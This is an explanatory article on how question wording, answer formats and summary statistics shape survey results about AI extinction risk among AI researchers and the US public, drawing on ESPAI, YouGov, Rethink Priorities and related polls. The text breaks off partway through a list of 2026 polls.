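# How question wording changes the answers in AI risk surveys of the public and of experts

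## What a wording experiment can show

For years, researchers and pollsters have asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. AI Impacts, a research group, repeatedly surveys authors at leading AI venues for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, surveys the public, as do pollsters working for the media. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise, collected estimates from experts and also surveyed the public. Most readers see the results summarised in one sentence, which says that the public is more worried about AI than the experts are, or sometimes that the experts are more worried.

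One poll from each group can't show which version is right. In an invented example, 60% of 1,000 adults say they are "very" or "somewhat" concerned that AI will cause human extinction, while 1,000 AI researchers, asked for the percentage chance of the same event, typically answer 5%. The adults may well be more worried, but a single group could have produced both results, because plenty of people who would put the chance at 5% would also call themselves somewhat concerned. The polls differ in who was asked, the question and the answer format. To measure the effect of the question alone, researchers have to keep the people the same and vary only the question.

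### The forbid and allow experiment

In the classic demonstration, the pollster Elmo Roper tested two versions of a question on Americans in 1940. Donald Rugg published the result in 1941. Half the sample heard, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow".

In a split-sample experiment, the researcher randomly assigns each person in a sample to one of two versions of a question, keeps the rest of the survey identical, and compares the answers. An interviewer can alternate the versions or flip a coin, as Frankovic explains in *Forbid Or Allow?*, though nowadays a computer usually does it. The two groups differ in age, politics and everything else only by chance, so any difference in their answers that is too big to be chance comes from the version they were given.

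In one half of Rugg's sample, 75% would "not allow" the speeches, but in the other half only 54% would "forbid" them. A government that doesn't allow a speech forbids it, so logically the two figures should match. Survey researchers call such a gap a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than by what it asks about.

(Other accounts put Rugg's figures at 62% and 46%. The likely reason is that people with no opinion stay in the total there and drop out of it in the 75% and 54%. The two pairs agree if roughly one person in six had no opinion. So even the size of this famous gap, 21 points or 16, depends on what the analyst does with "don't know".)

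The effect has replicated well. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, nearly 80% of their respondents opposed forbidding the speeches, while about 55% favoured allowing them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran the experiment on 36 samples in ten countries for *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), and the gap was statistically significant in 97% of the samples.

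The cause of this gap is less clear. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, proposed that it comes from indifferent people, who don't want to forbid the thing or endorse allowing it, so they say "no" to whichever question they get. A related idea is that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme to people with moderate views. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, tested this in ten experiments and found that it explains only part of the gap. She concluded that people with similar attitudes translate them into answers differently depending on whether the question says "forbid" or "allow".

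If that is right, neither 75% nor 54% is the true level of opposition. A split-sample experiment measures how much the wording changes the answers, but it doesn't show which wording is better. Schuman (2012) recalls an example in *Comment on David Moore’s “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)”*. A medical research society had asked the University of Michigan to survey support for its use of pound animals. Schuman had the society and an opponent write the questionnaire together, and he tested both wordings on split samples in the two places where they couldn't agree. One change of wording made little difference. The other made a clear difference, and the two parties still had to decide how to report it.

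Wording effects also vary from one test to another. Frankovic describes double-digit gaps as the exception, and she cites a 1989 test about a speech by an "admitted communist" in which 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. The effects can also depend on the population. In 1974 Schuman and Presser found that 65.8% of Americans said an opponent of religion should be allowed "to speak", but 71.7% agreed when the question said "the freedom to speak". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this with 23,370 people in 11 countries, using probability samples, which are drawn at random from the population, rather than opt-in panels, which people choose to join. The effect appeared again in the United States and four other countries, but not in the remaining six. So a wording change tested on AI researchers could have a larger effect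 on the public, or none.

### Why two separate polls are weaker evidence

Without the random split, the forbid and allow figures would be misleading. A reader who had only the 1940 "allow" result (75% against the speeches) and a 1970s "forbid" result (a little over 20% against) might attribute the whole gap of almost 55 points to wording. Results for both versions in both periods show that wording accounts for roughly 21 to 25 points and that changing opinion over three decades accounts for the rest.

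Comparing two polls from the same period raises a milder form of the same problem, because the polls usually differ in sample and question order as well as wording. In the 1970s, Tom W. Smith of the National Opinion Research Center noted that the Harris poll and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, showed very different levels of public confidence on several items, and even different trends. The comparison could not isolate the cause, so the General Social Survey's staff included experiments in their 1978 survey to investigate it.

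AI polls are no easier to compare. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that report public surveys about AI. Fourteen of them claimed a representative sample, but the papers used the term inconsistently, so two polls described as representative may have reached quite different people. A difference between the results of such polls can be a good reason to run a wording experiment, but it can't replace one.

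### How big a difference has to be

Two random halves will rarely give exactly the same percentage even if they hear the same question. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares giving some answer under each version, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of people who got each version. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical size from chance alone, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

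and 1.96 times this is the 95% margin. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, the difference they measured would land within that margin of the true one about 95% of the time. A gap larger than its margin is therefore hard to put down to chance.

Runestone Academy's *Example 3.1*, a statistics exercise, gives the group sizes for a 1976 version of the experiment that asked about speeches in favour of communism. Of 409 people who got the "forbid" version, 161 would forbid the speeches, or 39.4%. Of 432 who got the "allow" version, 189 would allow them, which leaves 243, or 56.3%, who would not. The gap is 16.9 points, and its standard error is

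$$\sqrt{\frac{0.563 \times 0.437}{432} + \frac{0.394 \times 0.606}{409}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 points. The margin is 6.7 points, so the wording effect was probably somewhere between 10 and 24 points. Chance is not a serious explanation here, though the exact size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

The same exercise includes a classroom test in which 11 students got an "allow" question and 14 got a "forbid" question. The gap was 13 points, not much smaller than in 1976, but the formula gives a margin of about 32 points. The formula is only a rough guide with so few people. An exact test shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the expected direction, about 38% of the time, so the students' answers are no evidence of a wording effect.

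Readers can easily apply the wrong margin of error to a published poll. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 points on a single percentage. If the pollster splits those people between two wordings, the margin on the difference is about 6 points, so a 4-point gap between the halves is weak evidence that the wording mattered. The margin also covers only chance, not bias from who declined to take part. A team that tests twenty wording changes that have no real effect should expect about one of them to produce a gap larger than the margin by chance.

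### Known sources of distortion

Survey researchers have used split samples to study many other ways a question can affect the answers people give. The ones below matter most for surveys about AI risk.

- Agreeing by habit: some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, so an agree-or-disagree item can draw more support than a question that offers both sides. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) covers a test of this on an item about women in politics. The form of the question changed the answers in 1974 and, by and large, again in 1982. Schuman and Presser nonetheless found the habit much less clear-cut than its reputation.
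- Anchoring: a number that people see before they answer pulls their estimates towards it. Klein and colleagues gave people a figure that was clearly too high or too low before asking for quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, and the pull appeared in every one of their 36 samples. A list of options can work in a similar way, since people take the range on offer as a hint about what is normal. Few people have a probability of AI catastrophe ready in their heads, so an example figure in the instructions could matter a good deal.
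- Question order: in a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans would let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, 73% would. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled data, but it was statistically significant in only 36% of their individual samples.
- A middle option, present or missing: if the list includes "neither" or "about the same", people without a firm view can choose it, and if it doesn't, they have to pick a side or skip the question. An explicit way to say "don't know" has a similar effect. When interviewers asked whether courts were too harsh on criminals, 6.8% said they didn't know. When the question itself offered not having enough information as an answer, 29.0% took it.
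- Two outcomes joined in one question: a person who gives 10% to "extinction or permanent disempowerment" may be thinking almost entirely of one or the other, and the analyst can't tell which. ESPAI includes a question of this kind.

A gap between answers about "extinction" and "extinction or disempowerment" may not be a framing effect, because the two phrases describe different events. The second includes the first and is at least as likely, so sensible respondents should give it an equal or higher probability. The gap would need another explanation only if respondents gave the narrower event the higher probability, by more than chance allows.

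### Probability, concern and priority

Headlines about "worry" mix three things. The first is the probability a person gives an outcome. The second is how concerned the person is, which also depends on how bad and how near the outcome seems, and on how often it comes to mind. The third is the priority the person would give the problem, or the policy they would support, which also depends on costs and competing problems.

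People's estimates of the risk from AI don't always match how concerned they are. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be very concerned, because that is a high chance of everyone dying, and may sign a statement calling the risk a global priority. Someone else may tell a pollster 30% and then not think about AI again for a month. Schuman and Presser found a similar gap on ordinary political issues, where people more readily said they felt extremely strongly about an issue than called it one of the most important for their vote. Concern also doesn't imply opposition. Tahaei and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans in which most supported developing AI and also expressed deep concerns about its future impact.

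Determining whether experts or the public are "more worried" about AI requires the same kind of measure from both groups. Comparing experts' probability estimates with the public's ratings of concern doesn't show which group is more worried.

### Medians, means and thresholds

When people answer in percentages, the analyst has to summarize hundreds of answers in one number. If nine people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50 percent, the median, or middle answer when they are put in order, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by nine, is 11%, but would fall to about 6% without the person who said 50%. The share above a threshold is the fraction of people whose answers pass a chosen level. Four of the nine gave answers of 10% or more, but only two gave answers of more than 10%, so the phrasing of the threshold matters when people answer in round numbers.

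So one survey can yield either "5%" or "11%" without anyone making an error. If a report gives the median for experts and the mean for the public, the public will probably look more alarmed even if both groups gave identical answers, because a few very high answers raise the mean but barely change the median.

The median also has a weakness, which is that a few changed answers can move it a lot. This happens because people like round numbers, so answers pile up at figures such as 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 people answer 5% or less, many of them exactly 5%, and the other 490 answer 10% or more, many of them exactly 10%. The median is 5%. If 20 people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, although 98% of the answers are the same as before. The share answering 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%, which reflects the change much more fairly. The margin formula above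 also applies to that share, but not to medians. The median can also stay the same when many answers change, as it would here if everyone who answered 20% switched to 50%.

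## Which outcome the expert question names

In January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from the 2023 round of ESPAI and is a median, which can be misleading when many answers are round numbers. AI Impacts had put three versions of the question to different researchers, and none was about extinction alone. The median was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third.

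*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses, and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

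Each person got one of three versions of the question at random, all about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the first version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years". Everyone also got a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

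| What people gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effects, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

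(One sentence in the paper describes the 41% to 51% as people who answered "greater than" 10%. The abstract and the chart use 10% or more, which is almost certainly right.)

### Extinction or disempowerment

The question combines extinction with a second outcome, so an answer of 5% means that the person's probability of extinction is at most 5%. AI Impacts didn't include a version that asked about extinction alone, so the results can't separate the two. People still often describe these results as the chance of extinction, and the paper's own section on them has the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

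Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledged in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that it isn't clear how much of the probability people place on literal extinction. She cited some evidence that the fraction is low, because some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction. Her team chose the broader phrase because they cared about any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity. The combined question works fine for that purpose. She adds that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, perhaps more than one would expect, if the two phrases bring different causes to mind.

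### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction or disempowerment; people could also use AI to build weapons, for example. The control version therefore describes a narrower event than the first version does, and the narrower event can't be more probable. Yet the median estimate for it is twice as high.

Most of this doubling comes from the median. In the first version 47% of people answered 10% or more, so the middle person was just below that level and the median was 5%. In the control version 51% did, so the middle person was just above it. The underlying gap is about 4 points, and the margin on it is

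$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1321} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{661}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. On this measure, chance could explain the whole puzzle.

The means also suggest a real effect. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the spread of the answers, so we can calculate a margin of error for the means. The control version's mean is 3.2 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The difference seems to come mostly from people who gave high probabilities, because the middle half of the answers spanned 29 points in the control version and 19 in the first. In 2022, AI Impacts had asked much smaller groups, of 149 and 162 people, the same two versions. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. The 4.8-point gap between the means has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the 2022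 result adds only a little evidence.

The gap between the control version and the 100-year version is much clearer, at 51% against 41%, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points. But these versions differ in both the cause and the deadline, and neither event includes the other, so the result is not illogical. About 6 of the 10 points separate the 100-year version from the first version, which differs from it only in having no deadline. People should give a lower probability when there is a deadline, so only the remaining 4 points or so are puzzling.

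If the effect is real, the best-known candidate explanation is support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. In their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, $s$, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of $A$ rather than its alternative $B$ is

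$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Spelling out a cause can increase $s(A)$ without making the event more likely. Suppose a researcher assigns a support of 1 to "future AI advances" causing a catastrophe and 9 to no catastrophe, and so answers 10%. If "inability to control" AI brings a more concrete story to mind and raises the support for catastrophe to 1.5, the answer becomes 1.5/10.5, or about 14%.

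Support theory mainly predicts that when people judge the parts of an event separately, the probabilities they give will add up to more than the probability given to the whole. Psychologists have also seen a stronger effect before, in which a single part gets a higher probability than the whole. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than other people gave to an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America.

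Alternatively, some researchers may simply have misread the control version. They may have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated how likely it was to end in catastrophe, which is a different and more probable event. ESPAI doesn't show whether this or support theory explains the effect. Either way, the effect is better described as a few points on the mean than as "twice the risk".

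### The question about extremely bad outcomes

In the HLMI question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in two of the three extinction-or-disempowerment versions. Grace and her colleagues take the similar answers as a sign that people who imagined extremely bad outcomes mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind.

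The means are less similar, at 9% here and between 14% and 19% in the other versions. The same people answered both kinds of question, so sampling can't easily explain the gap. If anything, the mean should be higher here, because "extremely bad" could include outcomes short of permanent disempowerment and because the question assumes HLMI. A researcher who sees an 80% chance that HLMI ever exists, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, would give an overall probability of about 8% (ignoring catastrophes from weaker AI).

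The answer format may lower the probability people give to "extremely bad". When the options have to sum to 100%, any probability given to "extremely bad" has to be taken from four other outcomes they can see. Someone asked only about catastrophe has to think of the alternatives unprompted. In support theory, listing the alternatives increases their support, $s(B)$. People can also assign milder worries to "on balance bad". However, offering five options could also raise answers, since a person with no idea might give each of them 20%. AI Impacts didn't randomise the format, so this explanation remains a guess.

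### Timeline answers moved more

ESPAI's questions about when AI will arrive show larger effects. Pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Other randomly chosen respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the second date shouldn't be 69 years after the first. The gap was over sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

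The two questions differed in more than the outcome they named, so this isn't a clean wording experiment. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people who got the jobs question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases first could easily have led them to give a later date.

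The other timeline experiment kept the event the same. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half got fixed numbers of years and gave a probability for each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group's. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

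The headline date of 2047 therefore combines one group's 2040 with another's 2057. This 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which was one of the survey's main findings. The shift is still informative, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. The headline date also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and pool the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

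### Does asking about extinction create the concern?

Some researchers object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. He also objects to having to assume HLMI, which not every researcher expects, and he declined to take part after reading the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

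Grace replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask about it, though not only about that. She has a point, because a pollster can't find out what probability people give an event without mentioning it. As for van Erven's complaint, the control version loosely names a mechanism and its answers were higher, so a more specific question might not have produced lower estimates.

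ESPAI can't test Dietterich's main objection, because every version mentions extinction. An open question, which people answer in their own words, comes closer.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first published results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. They coded 3.4% as existential risk, the source of the widely repeated 3% figure. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

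The UCL survey's 3.4% and ESPAI's 47% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the question created the concern. The 3.4% is the share of respondents whose greatest worry was existential risk. A researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities when they rated eleven scenarios. 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. In the UCL survey, no worry was the top choice of as many as 11% of respondents, so 3.4% is about a third of the highest share.

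The figure also depends on how the answers were coded. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although ESPAI's questions would cover much of what those respondents meant. Adding them to the figure gives at most 8.4%, or less if some answers got more than one code. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason, though she still considers such fears a small fraction of the picture.

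Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty among researchers. AI Impacts objects to the UCL survey's 4% response rate, its exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys, and the lack of any reported effort to measure nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. The 4% figure includes only the 4,260 people in the final analysis, out of 99,516 invited. The share of invited people who finished was about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for ESPAI.

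ESPAI had the higher response rate, but at 14% its sample could still be quite biased. Enthusiasts for the topic probably didn't produce its median of 5%, because respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. The UCL survey's low response rate doesn't show that its 3% is too low or too high. The difference between the questions is a more obvious reason for the gap between the surveys, but nobody knows how much it contributes because no study has randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other.

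### Other wordings, and newer surveys

A 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues asked about a different event. In it, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Such a war might leave most of humanity alive, and "plausible" sets no particular probability, so the 36% can't be compared directly with any ESPAI figure. Surveys can also disagree when their answer options match. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, used the same five outcomes as ESPAI's HLMI question and got a median of 2% for "extremely bad", while ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report the results of both the Michael and Zhang surveys.

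When a survey uses agree-or-disagree items, a journalist could take either an alarming or a reassuring headline from the same respondents. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, some of them from an AI safety fellowship. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but some people may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

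All of these surveys are fairly old for such a fast-changing field. AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but they don't appear to have come out by early December 2026. The 2023 round therefore remains the usual reference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, still cites it for expert timelines, with a caution about framing effects.

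*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In ESPAI 2023, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but some of the difference could come from the wording, because ESPAI asked which pace would make people "most optimistic for humanity's future" and had no option to stop.

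## How the public's answers were collected

Pollsters survey the public about AI far more often than anyone surveys AI researchers, but they rarely randomise the wording. The few split-sample experiments on attitudes to AI risk have mostly found small effects or none. The large differences appear between separate polls, which differ in answer format, sample and date as well as wording.

### Randomised tests

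In July 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, surveyed 395 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They typed in the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause within 50, 100 and 500 years. Some, presumably chosen at random, read that humans might "go extinct", and the others read that humans might "be wiped out". The intern's write-up, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, reports no significant difference between the groups. Across both groups, the median answer for 100 years was 5% and the mean was 16%.

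The test was too small to be conclusive. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between their 100-year means was about 4.5 points. Even if the wording "be wiped out" had raised the mean by a quarter, the test would probably not have detected it.

The answer format may well matter more than the verb. In a 2013 survey of four countries by Randle and Eckersley, 24% of respondents put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in another survey where people typed in a number. Randle and Eckersley offered a list of options that started at 1 in 100 and labelled 2 in 10 a "slight possibility", so anyone who thought the risk was slight had a reason to pick 20%. The two surveys also differed in country and date, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even the same question can give unstable results when the probabilities are tiny. In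 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked two groups of more than 200 Mechanical Turk workers an identically worded question, and the median answer was 1% in one group and less than a thousandth of a percent in the other.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the name of the technology for their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. They showed 2,000 people ten applications and asked which ones used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with each person randomly assigned one of the four terms. According to the report's *Appendix C*, the term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Translate and driverless cars. In another experiment, the same people said whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed, and here the term made no detectable difference. People apparently picture different machines when they hear different words, but are about equally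 cautious about all of them. (About 82% agreed with the statement, which left little room for one term to draw more agreement than another.)

In April 2023, YouGov ran a test closer to the subject of AI risk. Earlier that month, it had told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a six-month pause on some AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% had supported a pause. To check whether this introduction had swayed them, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 other people one of three versions of the question.

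| Version of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 57% | 22% |
| The technology leaders' fears (original wording) | 61% | 19% |
| Their fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between any two is around 7.5 points, so chance could easily explain these gaps. The original wording got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a drop larger than any of the gaps between wordings. The first poll came shortly after the leaders published their open letter, and people in the second had just answered a series of questions about human extinction. Comparing the 69% with the 57% would therefore overstate the introduction's effect, giving 12 points instead of the roughly 4 found in the random test.

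Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative people are offered. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safety requirements. The description of the ban was identical, but this isn't a framing effect because the alternatives were different policies. The report also doesn't describe randomly splitting respondents between the two questions.

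A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), varied what people read before they answered, rather than the questions. In it, 718 Americans read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the articles used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and the other half described the same systems in mechanical terms. The wording had little or no effect on nearly every measure. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change. So an alarming introduction to a poll question could plausibly shift some answers, but more through its content than its style.

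### Rethink Priorities and YouGov in April 2023

Later in April 2023, Rethink Priorities reworked several of YouGov's questions and put them to 2,444 US adults recruited through Prolific, an opt-in site for paid research. It then adjusted the answers to match the US adult population. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the results.

| Subject | YouGov | Rethink Priorities |
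|---|---|---|
| A pause on some AI development | "More than 1,000 technology leaders" want one, critics disagree: 60% support, 20% oppose | "Some" technology leaders want one, others disagree: 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Likelihood that AI causes extinction | No deadline: 44% very or somewhat likely | Within 10 years: 9% moderately likely or more. Within 50 years: 22% |
| Concern or worry | Concern that AI will end the human race: 46% very or somewhat concerned | Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects: 28% a fair amount or more |
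| AI compared with other causes of extinction | Each of nine causes rated separately: AI fifth for concern | One most likely cause chosen from a list: 4% chose AI |

Nobody was randomly assigned to one poll or the other, so wording is only one possible cause of the differences between them. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral question may explain the lower support for a pause. YouGov's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since adding the critics' view lowered support by only a point. Differences between the samples could be responsible instead. On another question, Elsey and Moss found 70% in favour of a federal agency regulating AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, while a Monmouth University poll from January had found 55% with nearly the same wording.

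The extinction questions describe different events. A person who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years can, without contradiction, tell YouGov that this is likely and tell Rethink Priorities that it is not at all likely within 50 years. Rethink Priorities asked the same people about 10 and 50 years, and they could see both deadlines and adjust their answers. Deadlines may have less effect when each person sees only one. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI's effect on jobs, they randomly gave people a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none, and the answers did not differ detectably.

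The gap between "concern" and "worry" is harder to attribute to the event each question described, because Rethink Priorities asked about all of AI's negative effects, not just extinction, and still got the lower figure. Elsey and Moss point out that people can say they are "concerned" because an outcome seems probable, would be terrible, or makes them anxious. They asked about worry in daily life to isolate the anxiety. YouGov also found that 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, so part of the 46% for AI may reflect a general readiness to say "somewhat concerned" about any disaster on a list.

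### The CAIS statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and company leaders, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults in early June. Elsey and Moss report in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) that 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When the question was whether respondents supported or opposed it, 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral.

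Everyone answered in both formats, in random order. This avoids differences between samples, but people who have just agreed with a statement may feel they should also support it, so the design could hide part of the effect. Comparing only each person's first answer would have given a proper split-sample test, but the report doesn't include that comparison. The result also can't rule out agreement by habit, since asking whether people "support" something encourages a yes almost as much as asking whether they "agree" with it.

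In the same poll, 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. At least 27% must therefore have agreed with the statement while worrying little.

People also gave a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, so the public can appear very sceptical or very alarmed depending on which figure is reported. An estimated 13% of people answered exactly zero. In April, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal options instead, and an estimated 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". The deadline also changed, from 10 or 50 years to 2100, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone. Still, many people who would choose "not at all likely" from a list probably type 1% or more when they have to give a number. Elsey and Moss warn that such answers could be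 "very susceptible" to the wording and the options offered, and that people may not fully understand what their percentages imply.

### Naming the risk

All of these questions mention AI, which prompts people to think of it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, instead uses an open question that asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Its staff count anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers, but not those who just write "technology". The share counted was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in 2026.

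In April 2023, 12% of people in this survey named AI unprompted, while 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. Much of that gap is probably due to YouGov mentioning AI in its question, but the tasks also differ. As with the open question put to AI researchers, a person can be very concerned about AI and still put other threats first.

The samples are small, with about 300 Americans in each, recruited on Prolific. The rise from 7% to 24% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance can't explain it, but the step from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. People on Prolific do many academic surveys, and some may have learned about AI risk that way. The Observatory's author calls the method rough, says some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. The upward trend is better evidence than any single figure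 because the question and the recruitment site stayed the same.

Naming a cause can also produce illogical answers. YouGov's second April 2023 poll asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Larger shares of the same people then said they were concerned about particular causes, including 46% for AI and 66% for nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so the extra concern must come from the prompt or the order of the questions. Similarly, ESPAI's question about losing control of AI drew higher probabilities than its broader question about AI. In a later YouGov survey, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. This is lower than the 46% for AI, even though AI is a technology, but it is weak evidence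 of the same effect because the surveys took place at different times.

### "Could", "risk" and "likely" in 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI and human survival in 2026, with very different results.

- "Could potentially threaten": in September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
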